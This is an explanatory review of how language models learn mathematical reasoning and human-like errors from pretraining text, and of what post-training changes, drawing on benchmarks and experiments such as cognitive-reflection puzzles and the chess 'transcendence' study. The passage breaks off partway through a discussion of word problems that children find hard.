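# Mathematical reasoning in language models: human errors learned in pretraining and what post-training changes

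## Base models, post-training and how mathematical ability is measured

Large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time, now produce new results on open problems in mathematics, such as those in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. When the non-profit First Proof (2026) set ten research problems in October 2026, the best AI system solved nine and the model GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, with no human input. Scores from 2022 to 2025 on school and competition problems are therefore historical evidence of how a certain kind of training changed a certain model, and don't show the limits of what AI can do today.

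Language models learn most of their mathematics from text that people wrote, and people make mistakes. This suggests that training on human text alone gives a model human errors along with human knowledge, and that a later stage, post-training, has to recover the careful reasoning. Whether this claim is right depends on what each stage of training does, how a model produces an answer, and what a test score measures.

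Most of the evidence comes from three sets of problems. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The leading models are now tested on much harder problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. Each question has a statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

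### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for one family of models. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining. About three quarters of this data was general web pages, and under 3% was web pages with mathematical content.

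A base model is a language model that has had no post-training. Given a question, it produces text that is likely to follow such a question in its training data. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this word problem as an illustration: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? A base model may continue with the answer, 9, but it may also continue with the next question on a worksheet or a list of multiple-choice options. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that it may even give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, because good textbooks do this on purpose. This would still be a reasonable prediction of text. Researchers usually avoid the problem by putting a few solved examples before the question (a few-shot prompt), which makes an answer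 in the same form the most likely continuation.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Chan and colleagues count it as the later part of pretraining, so in their usage a model that has finished mid-training but not begun post-training is still a base model. Mid-training data can differ greatly from ordinary web text. One recipe in the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the share of mathematics and code to about 70%. The mid-training data in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) are questions with answers, all formatted as chats and some with the reasoning written out.

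Mid-training raised the larger Olmo 3 model's score on MATH from 26.7% to 46.9%. The higher score came after merging two mid-training runs, each of which used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the amount in pretraining. The mix deliberately included instructions with responses and long worked solutions, some of which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had generated. When Ettinger and colleagues left this material out of an intermediate version of the mix, the average on their mathematics tests was 43.1 instead of 48.7. So many base models are no longer trained only on human text. They have also learned from a fair amount of reasoning generated by post-trained models, and if such a base model reasons well, that doesn't show that human text alone would have been enough.

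Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still predicts the next token, but, as Chan and colleagues explain, special markers now show where the user's instruction ends and the response begins, and only the response tokens count in training. Because a successful response always follows the marker, the model becomes likely to produce one there. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses to widen the gap in probability between them. The last stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. Some developers skip the other stages and apply reinforcement learning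 directly to a base model.

When a model of this kind is given the apples problem, the chat software wraps the question in the markers, and the model is very unlikely to continue with the rest of a worksheet. It writes that 23 minus 20 is 3, adds 6, and gives 9. If the same problem came up during reinforcement learning, the model might generate eight solutions, six ending in 9 and two in some other number. The program would reward the six that ended in 9, regardless of their steps.

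Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. The first finished version of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of pretraining, including mid-training, and about 9 days of post-training.

To compare the stages experimentally, researchers need access to the model at each stage, which few developers provide. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models that anyone can download, and these are worse at research mathematics than the leading models. In First Proof's test, only one system was built on such a model, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

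### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the output as a sequence of steps, each a single deduction or calculation, with the answer coming from the last step.

In the apples example, the model answered 27 when the solved example in its prompt contained only a question and an answer. When the solved example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues found the same effect across several sets of word problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model more than doubled its score on GSM8K. That score set a record, beating a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained for the task and paired with a second model to check its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)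 cites the largest GPT-3 model's gain, from 16% to 47%. The GPT-3 models in the study had probably already been instruction-tuned, so the result for PaLM, a base model, is better evidence of what prompting alone can do. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps.

Writing the steps down can help because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so once the model has written the 3, it can use it to get to 9. Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations. To test whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, they had models write a row of dots before the answer, and accuracy stayed about the same as without any steps. To test whether the worked examples only call up relevant knowledge, they had models write the reasoning after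 the answer, and again saw almost no gain. Writing just an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. The gain seems to depend on reasoning in words before giving the answer.

### Sampling, voting and pass@k

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small technical variations. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's answer to the apples problem is 9 with probability 0.6, 29 (the result of leaving out the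 lunch) with probability 0.3, and 27 with probability 0.1. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Ettinger and colleagues tested their post-trained models at temperature 0.6.

With sampling, a model can answer the same question many times. In majority voting, a program collects the final answers from the sampled solutions and keeps the most common one. This works even when the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers are spread over many different values. If 40% of the solutions end in the right number and no wrong number gets more than 10%, the right number is easily the most common.

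But voting fails when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If a model answers 10 cents in 55% of its solutions and 5 cents in the other 45%, a large enough vote will nearly always return the wrong answer. Voting removes occasional slips but makes a mistake shared by most solutions even more likely to be the final answer, which is one reason to distinguish between the two kinds of error.

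The measure called pass@k is more generous. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each try, ten tries contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p across problems gives the wrong result. For example, if p is 0.2 on one problem and 0 on another, the average p is again 0.1, but the average pass@10 is only about 45%, because more tries don't help on the second problem.

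A high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers, but a user still has to know which of the k answers is right. At large k, correct answers can also come from luck. A program that picked uniformly at random from the thousand possible AIME answers would get a given problem right at least once in a thousand tries about 63% of the time.

### What a score measures

Nearly all these tests grade only the final answer, so they can credit faulty reasoning or reject a solution whose steps were right. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which the model LaMDA 137B had reached the right answer, and in two of them the steps were wrong and the answer was right by coincidence. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a model works out that two daughters planted 10 flowers together and 5 each, then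 states a final answer of 6.

A model's score on a math benchmark can fall for reasons that have almost nothing to do with mathematics. When Ettinger and colleagues added the special chat markers to their mid-training data, the score on GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the model had started to print the markers in its output and the grading program could no longer find the answer. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

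This is worth keeping in mind when reading the scores of the larger Olmo 3 model after each stage of training, in percent:

| After this stage | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 26.7 | – |
| Mid-training | 46.9 | – |
| Further training on long documents | 42.9 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 95.6 | 66.2 |
| Preference tuning | 95.9 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.1 | 72.5 |
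| Longer reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 78.1 |

Post-training surely accounts for some of the rise from 42.9 to 95.6, but the team tested base models and post-trained models on different suites. The suite for post-trained models allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, which left room for very long reasoning. The rise therefore reflects a combination of better reasoning, a stronger tendency to answer in the expected form, and a different test. After that stage, MATH scores are too close to the maximum to show much, and only the AIME, where the team averaged 32 attempts at each question, still separates the stages.

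### Two readings of the claim

The claim that human text teaches human mistakes, and that post-training recovers sound reasoning, contains two claims which could be true or false separately.

On the first reading, base models make the mistakes typical of people. Evidence against this would be errors that people seldom make, or errors spread over many wrong answers where people tend to give the same one. The answer of 27 in the apples example is weak evidence of this kind, since it is only one case. Someone who overlooked the lunch would say 29, and someone who added up every number would say 49, but it is hard to see how a person would get 27. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's failed solutions and judged 46% to be almost right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step. They found serious failures of understanding or coherence in the rest. The slips seem like ones people make, but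 we can't tell how human the errors are overall without people's solutions to the same problems.

Even if a model's errors matched human errors perfectly, they could have a different cause. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore". Most of the models usually concluded that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow, though people make the same mistake. The same models were about as likely to draw the valid conclusion, that Sam made dinner, when the second premise was that Ann had lunch. Chan and colleagues explain that the models complete a pattern in the wording by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. If they are right, the models' error only looks like the human one. Properly supporting the claim that models learn human mistakes requires problems on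 which human intuition and simple copying lead to different wrong answers.

On the second reading, careful step-by-step reasoning appears dependably only after post-training. A base model that reasoned well and reliably would count against this, and so would a post-trained model whose reasoning failed when someone reworded the problem. PaLM's result already rules out an extreme version of this reading, since eight examples in a prompt were enough to elicit reasoning without further training. The base version of Olmo 3 solves 80.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but it may not count as dependable, because it still misses about one in five and owes part of its skill to the worked solutions in mid-training. The second reading depends largely on what counts as dependable, and testing that requires repeated sampling to distinguish a model that solves a problem every time from one that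 solves it only occasionally.

Chan and colleagues also object that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at the right one, in which case it reveals no limit on the model's reasoning. This is a serious problem for the claim that post-training improves reasoning, because the gain may come partly from following the instruction at all. It is less of a problem for the claim that models learn human errors in pretraining, because a base model that reproduces a textbook's deliberate error is still reproducing an error that people make. Chan and colleagues doubt that solved examples in the prompt do more than reduce the problem, since a model may pick up only their format.

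## Why predicting human text reproduces human mistakes

The number that pretraining makes smaller is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token. Nothing in it depends on whether the text is true. For one question, averaged over all the texts that ask it, the loss is

L = − Σ q(a) log p(a).

Here q(a) is the share of the texts that give the answer a, p(a) is the probability that the model gives to a, and the sum runs over every possible answer. Answers of several tokens work the same way, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss splits into two sums:

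L = − Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log (q(a) / p(a)).

The left-hand sum depends only on the texts, so training can't change it. The right-hand sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p(a) equals q(a) for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether the answers are right or wrong.

Suppose that 70% of the texts about a puzzle give the intuitive error (the wrong answer people are tempted to give) and 30% give the right answer. A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the right answer with probability 99% has a loss of 3.23, because it assigns only 1% probability to the answer in most of the texts. Further training on these texts would make the more accurate model worse at the puzzle.

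Real models don't reach the lowest possible loss, and most problems have no frequency to match because the exact problem never appeared in the training text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Base models still seem to match frequencies in one respect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them for it. The researchers propose that calibration comes from reducing the loss. A model that was 70% confident on questions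 where it was right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by giving its most common answers slightly less probability, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

Base models are calibrated only if they can predict what kind of answer they are about to give. When they wrote a chain of thought first, they were no longer reliably calibrated. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so a calibrated model can still be very confident in a common mistake on some of them.

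### Shared errors and scattered errors

Even if a model's probabilities match how often people give each answer, the decoding method can change how often the model gives them. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the intuitive error in the puzzle above from 70% to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Greedy decoding raises it to 100%. In both cases, the model gives the wrong answer more often than the people it learned from.

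If 40% of the texts get a problem right and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers, a model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer about 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, since 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.73. With greedy decoding, it always gives the right answer. The model is then much more accurate than its sources. Low temperature and greedy decoding can't correct an error that most writers share, however, because they favor the most common answer, as majority voting does.

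Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess, where ratings measure players' strength. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only moves and results, with no board, rules or ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players below 1500 didn't play better than those players.

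Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, the model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player. If every player is equally likely to supply the next move, the model with the lowest loss plays the average of all the players, which can't do better than the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Weak players may play reasonably for most of a game, and they blunder in different ways, so the vote usually removes their blunders. Consistent with this explanation, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

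The method works only if the best move gets the most votes, which requires the players' mistakes to differ. The theory also assumes that the test positions resemble the training positions. Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on players below 1500 failed because its data had too little variety, and they did find less variety of moves in the stronger players' games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. If so, the stronger players shared gaps in their understanding that voting could not correct. Zhang and colleagues present the effect as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

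The gain can be very large when the errors are independent. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small model trained on their writing got over 80% of the facts right with greedy decoding, but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, much as many pupils add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators.

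When half of the training solutions were correct, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability of that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. With the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8% in a model with 86 million parameters, and slightly closer to 50% when the solutions had equal length. With random errors it was 59.0%, so training favoured correct solutions slightly more than their frequency alone would explain. The gap between random errors and the false rule was larger in answers generated with greedy decoding, where 52.8% were correct after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. When the false rule supplied 80% of the training solutions, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 90% of pairs.

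Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, where the correct version got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this exception. The experiment is also artificial because nothing else in the training text contradicted the false rule. The web text used to train a base model includes many correct textbooks, which may make a false rule harder to sustain.

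Shared errors may also do less damage in practice because the loss depends on what people write down, which can differ a lot from what they would say if asked. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so voting can fail, but they point out that a model can still outperform its sources if people write more about the subjects they know. Someone who publishes an explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle probably knows that the ball costs 5 cents, while most people who would say 10 cents never write about it. A mistake shared by 70% of people could therefore be rare in the training text. The next section covers experiments that test directly whether models make such mistakes anyway.

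### Errors from rare tasks and rare answers

Some of a model's errors come from human text even though no person made them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's accuracy depends on how probable the task, the input and the correct answer are in its training text. They expected this to hold even for tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as counting.

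Their argument uses Bayes' rule, according to which

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer).

If a question has only one correct answer, P(question | answer) should be zero for every other answer, so how common the answers are shouldn't matter. But a model's estimates are never perfect, and some wrong answers keep a positive value. P(answer) then gives more weight to whichever answer is more common in text. Suppose a list has 29 letters, and a model's imperfect count gives a factor of 0.5 to the answer 29 and 0.4 to 30. If 30 is twice as common in text as 29, the products are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, and the model answers 30. GPT-4 made exactly this mistake in one of the tests. The problem is worse for rare tasks, because the model has had less training on them and its estimates are less accurate.

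McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4's results on the mathematical ones, and on sorting, include these pairs:

| Task | Version and accuracy | Version and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a linear function | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |
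| Multiply three-digit numbers | Written in digits: 46% | Written in words with alternating capitals: 17% |

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so that function is common on the web, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no particular use. The performance gap remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both functions the same correct outputs. Sorting numbers is a check on the explanation, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both. Alphabetical order, by contrast, is roughly 150 times as common in web text as its reverse.

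Counting gave similar results. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The models often counted words more accurately when the right number was a multiple of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how common the number was in text and at 0.70 with how large it was. The probability of the input mattered less on most tasks, though McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did arithmetic better with common numbers.

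These faults are different from copied human errors. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Probably no one had written this wrong answer on the web, and a person who can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit on paper can do this calculation too. The error arises because people write about some calculations far more often than others, so removing every false statement from the training text wouldn't solve the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) notes that models can make mistakes even when their training data contains none. Taking a majority vote over several attempts might not help either, because a model that is biased toward 30 on one try will probably be biased toward it on the next.

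The linear functions in the table are better evidence than reverse alphabetical sorting of a fault that people don't necessarily share. People also learn the alphabet forwards, and many would probably make more mistakes sorting words in reverse.

McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks and answers are harder for models, not that models can't handle them. In most of the tests, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Both GPT models had also been through post-training, so the results show that instruction tuning hadn't removed the effect, but not how large it is in a base model. When the team later tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the effect was weaker but still present.

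### How the context sets the level

The frequencies that a model learns depend on everything that comes before the answer. If a worksheet is full of mistakes, a careless student probably filled it in, and the next answer is likely to be wrong too. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 80% of worksheets come from careful students who get 95% of their answers right, and 20% come from careless students who get 50% right. The first answer on a worksheet is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. If that answer is wrong, the worksheet is more likely to have come from a careless student, and the probability that the next answer is right falls to 63%. After three wrong answers it is about 50%. A model with the lowest possible loss would assign these same probabilities, even if it could solve every problem on the worksheet.

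*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found this pattern in computer code. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. Codex had learned only to predict text and code, so it still counts as a base model here. The researchers gave it the beginnings of programs, some with subtle bugs, and tested the code it wrote next. Codex wrote worse code after a buggy beginning. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between buggy and clean beginnings grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as unwanted imitation: in the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and larger models are better at predicting that.

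A buggy beginning can also make the task harder, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much steeper fall. On one set of problems, the models' first-try success rate was between 41% and 55% with a sound beginning, and between 0.5% and 3% with one containing a potential bug. The models did better with no beginning at all than with a potentially buggy one. When the researchers read the best model's failed programs, they found two common patterns, neither of which requires the model to be imitating a bad programmer. In some programs, the model continued as though the bug weren't there. In others, it changed its approach but failed to work around the bug.

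Errors caused by imitation are easier to distinguish from errors caused by difficulty when the flawed context doesn't change the task. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) asked models to classify sentences after seeing a few examples with wrong labels. The models made more mistakes than they did after correctly labeled examples, even though the new sentences were no harder. A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and switching off the later layers raised accuracy. This suggests that the earlier layers had already produced information pointing to the right label, and that the later layers replaced it with the pattern in the prompt.

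Still, a model's accuracy can drop for reasons other than matching the level of a bad author. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions with an extra statement in the context. A false statement reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also reduced accuracy, though by less, and so did the model's own earlier answer. Some of the drop must therefore come from how nearby text affects a model's output, whatever the quality of that text.

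Flawed context matters for mathematics because a model's own earlier steps are part of its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in long tasks, models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were visible. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models in that study had to look up a number at every turn and add it to a running total. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved its performance, which was possible because the task didn't require the older ones. A proof usually depends on its earlier steps, so the same remedy wouldn't work there.

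Larger models weren't less prone to this effect, and asking the models to check their work didn't fully remove it. It disappeared when the models, which were from the Qwen3 family, used their thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before each answer, as they learned to do in post-training.

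## Experiments comparing the mistakes of models and people

Only experiments can settle whether models make the same mistakes as people, including mistakes that people seldom write down. Three studies from 2023 to 2025 compared models with people directly or with earlier psychological findings about people. The models they tested are now several generations old, but each study included both base and post-trained models, which are needed to test the claim about pretraining.

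### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The bat-and-ball puzzle is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. The original problems and their solutions are easy to find on the web, so a model may have memorised them. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) therefore used 150 new problems, 50 for each of the three originals, written by research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis.

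In one of the price puzzles, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. If the rice cooker costs x, then x + (x + 40) = 200, so x = 80. The intuitive wrong answer is $160, which comes from subtracting 40 from 200. The machine puzzles are about people or machines working side by side. If 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, 5 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 5 rooms, but people tend to continue the series and say 5 hours. The doubling puzzles are about exponential growth. If a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock after 264 days, it covers half the rock after 263 days, but people tend to halve 264 and say 132.

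The model text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from late 2022, gave the intuitive error on 86.7% of the 150 puzzles, the right answer on 5.3%, and some other wrong answer on 8%. The price and doubling puzzles are better evidence because neither 160 nor 132 appears in the question, so a model can't get them by copying. In the machine puzzles, the question contains both the right answer and the intuitive error. Some weak models got many of these right by accident because they tended to repeat numbers from the prompt.

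Text-davinci-003 wasn't a base model, so its 86.7% may not reflect pretraining alone. OpenAI had instruction-tuned it on responses written by people and then trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that predicted which responses people would prefer. ChatGPT, the next model, gave the intuitive error on only about 5% of the puzzles. Because both models were post-trained, the large improvement between them can't show what post-training as a whole does to a base model.

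Hagendorff and Fabi also tested some real base models, including BLOOM and LLaMA 7B. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model gave the intuitive error:

| Model | Price puzzles | Machine puzzles | Doubling puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (base) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| BLOOM (base) | 52 | 54 | 42 |
| LLaMA 7B (base) | 88 | 52 | 38 |
| text-davinci-001 (post-trained) | 90 | 64 | 94 |
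| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 100 | 66 | 94 |
| ChatGPT (post-trained) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4 (post-trained) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BLOOM averages 49% over the three kinds of puzzle, and LLaMA 7B averages 59%. Hagendorff and Fabi's overall figures are 56% and 63%, but these include 50 trick questions with no mathematics, such as where whales have their gills.

LLaMA 7B gave the intuitive wrong answer to 88% of the price puzzles and the right answer to 2%. This is the clearest sign in the study that pretraining alone can produce a human-looking error. The model's rate of intuitive errors was almost the same as that of text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker base model, was also nearly always wrong, but it made other kinds of errors. The doubling puzzles fit the pattern less well, because LLaMA 7B got them all wrong but most of its errors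 were not the intuitive one.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), the published version of the study, added 455 human participants, who gave the intuitive error 55% of the time and the right answer 38% of the time. In this version, text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive error 80% of the time. However, Hagendorff and Fabi had used greedy decoding, which can turn a common error into a model's only answer, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had a stronger tendency to make the error than people do.

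Hagendorff and Fabi also removed the misleading wording from the puzzles. In the altered price puzzle, the food processor costs $40, so the rice cooker costs $160. With this change, text-davinci-003 solved all the price puzzles and 95% of the whole set. This shows that the model could subtract, but not that it could have solved the original puzzles, because the right answer to each altered puzzle is the intuitive wrong answer to the original. The model answered $160 to the price puzzle with or without the words "more than".

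This suggests that a model could learn the error from text without mistakes. Many ordinary word problems give a total and one of its parts, and are solved by subtraction. A model trained on many of these and few puzzles like the bat and ball may subtract in both cases. People seem to do something similar, since they tend to replace the hard question with an easier one. Models and people would then give the same wrong answer even if nobody had written it down.

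When Hagendorff and Fabi added "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-003 still made the intuitive error on 70.7% of the puzzles and was right on only 18%. In the published study, an instruction to use algebra worked better. Intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but right answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%.

Solved examples had a larger effect. With 45 of them in the prompt, text-davinci-003 got 77.5% of the tasks right, about the same as ChatGPT's 79.5% without examples (both figures include the trick questions). Hagendorff and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 needed two examples to reach 92% on the machine puzzles, seven to reach 92% on the doubling puzzles, and 30 to reach 78% on the price puzzles. But each kind of puzzle has its own simple formula. The answer is the time given in the question for most machine puzzles, the total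 time minus one unit for doubling puzzles, and half the difference between the total and the stated amount for price puzzles. The model may have learned these formulas from the examples, in which case it wouldn't necessarily do better on a new kind of puzzle.

OpenAI has not published enough about ChatGPT's training to explain why it did so much better. ChatGPT wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers, but when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, its accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and that the models' immediate answers had improved too, possibly because of exposure to similar tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi also suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause.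 But OpenAI had already used this method on text-davinci-003, so it could explain the difference only if OpenAI used it differently or more extensively on ChatGPT.

### The same puzzles during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on recent base models in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the pretraining of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. All the checkpoints came from before mid-training, so the worked solutions that developers add at that stage did not influence the results.

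The researchers generated 200 variants of each puzzle from a template. They compared the probability the model gave to the correct answer with the probability it gave to the intuitive error, rather than asking it to write a response, so it couldn't lose points for writing something other than an answer.

The smaller model mostly favoured the intuitive error on the bat-and-ball and doubling puzzles throughout pretraining. After enough training, the larger model favoured the correct answer at some checkpoints and the intuitive error at others, sometimes returning to the error after it seemed to have stopped favouring it.

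Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in several other tests. In one, the prompt contains three solved problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The larger model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout training, and a single additional training step barely changed its probabilities, so the jumps don't look like random noise. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced mode-hopping but didn't eliminate it. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and more general ways of computing an answer compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

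So a base model from 2025 can still favour the intuitive error without any post-training. But pretraining can also lead a larger base model to favour the right answer without any written steps, and a researcher who tested only one checkpoint might have reported either result. The method compares only two answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would write either of them.

### Word problems that children find hard

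Researchers use the Cognitive Reflection Test to look for a particular wrong answer. They can also test whether the problems that are hard for people are hard for models. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) did this with arithmetic word problems. They divided problem solving into understanding the text, planning the calculation and carrying it out. For each step, they chose one difficulty that earlier research had found in children.

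They then generated 500 pairs of new problems for each difficulty. The problems in a pair are as similar as possible except for the feature under test, so a difference in accuracy should come from that feature.

For the first step, the feature was whether the wording suggests the right operation. In one problem, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, and Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery. Avery has 33 desks, so Natalie has 33 − 16 = 17. This wording is consistent, because "fewer" suggests subtraction. In an inconsistent version, the last statement would be that Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. The answer is still 17, but "more" suggests addition, which would give 49. Both children and adults make more mistakes with inconsistent wording. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar of their problems, and it sometimes turned an inconsistent statement into a consistent one,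 so they had to filter these cases out.

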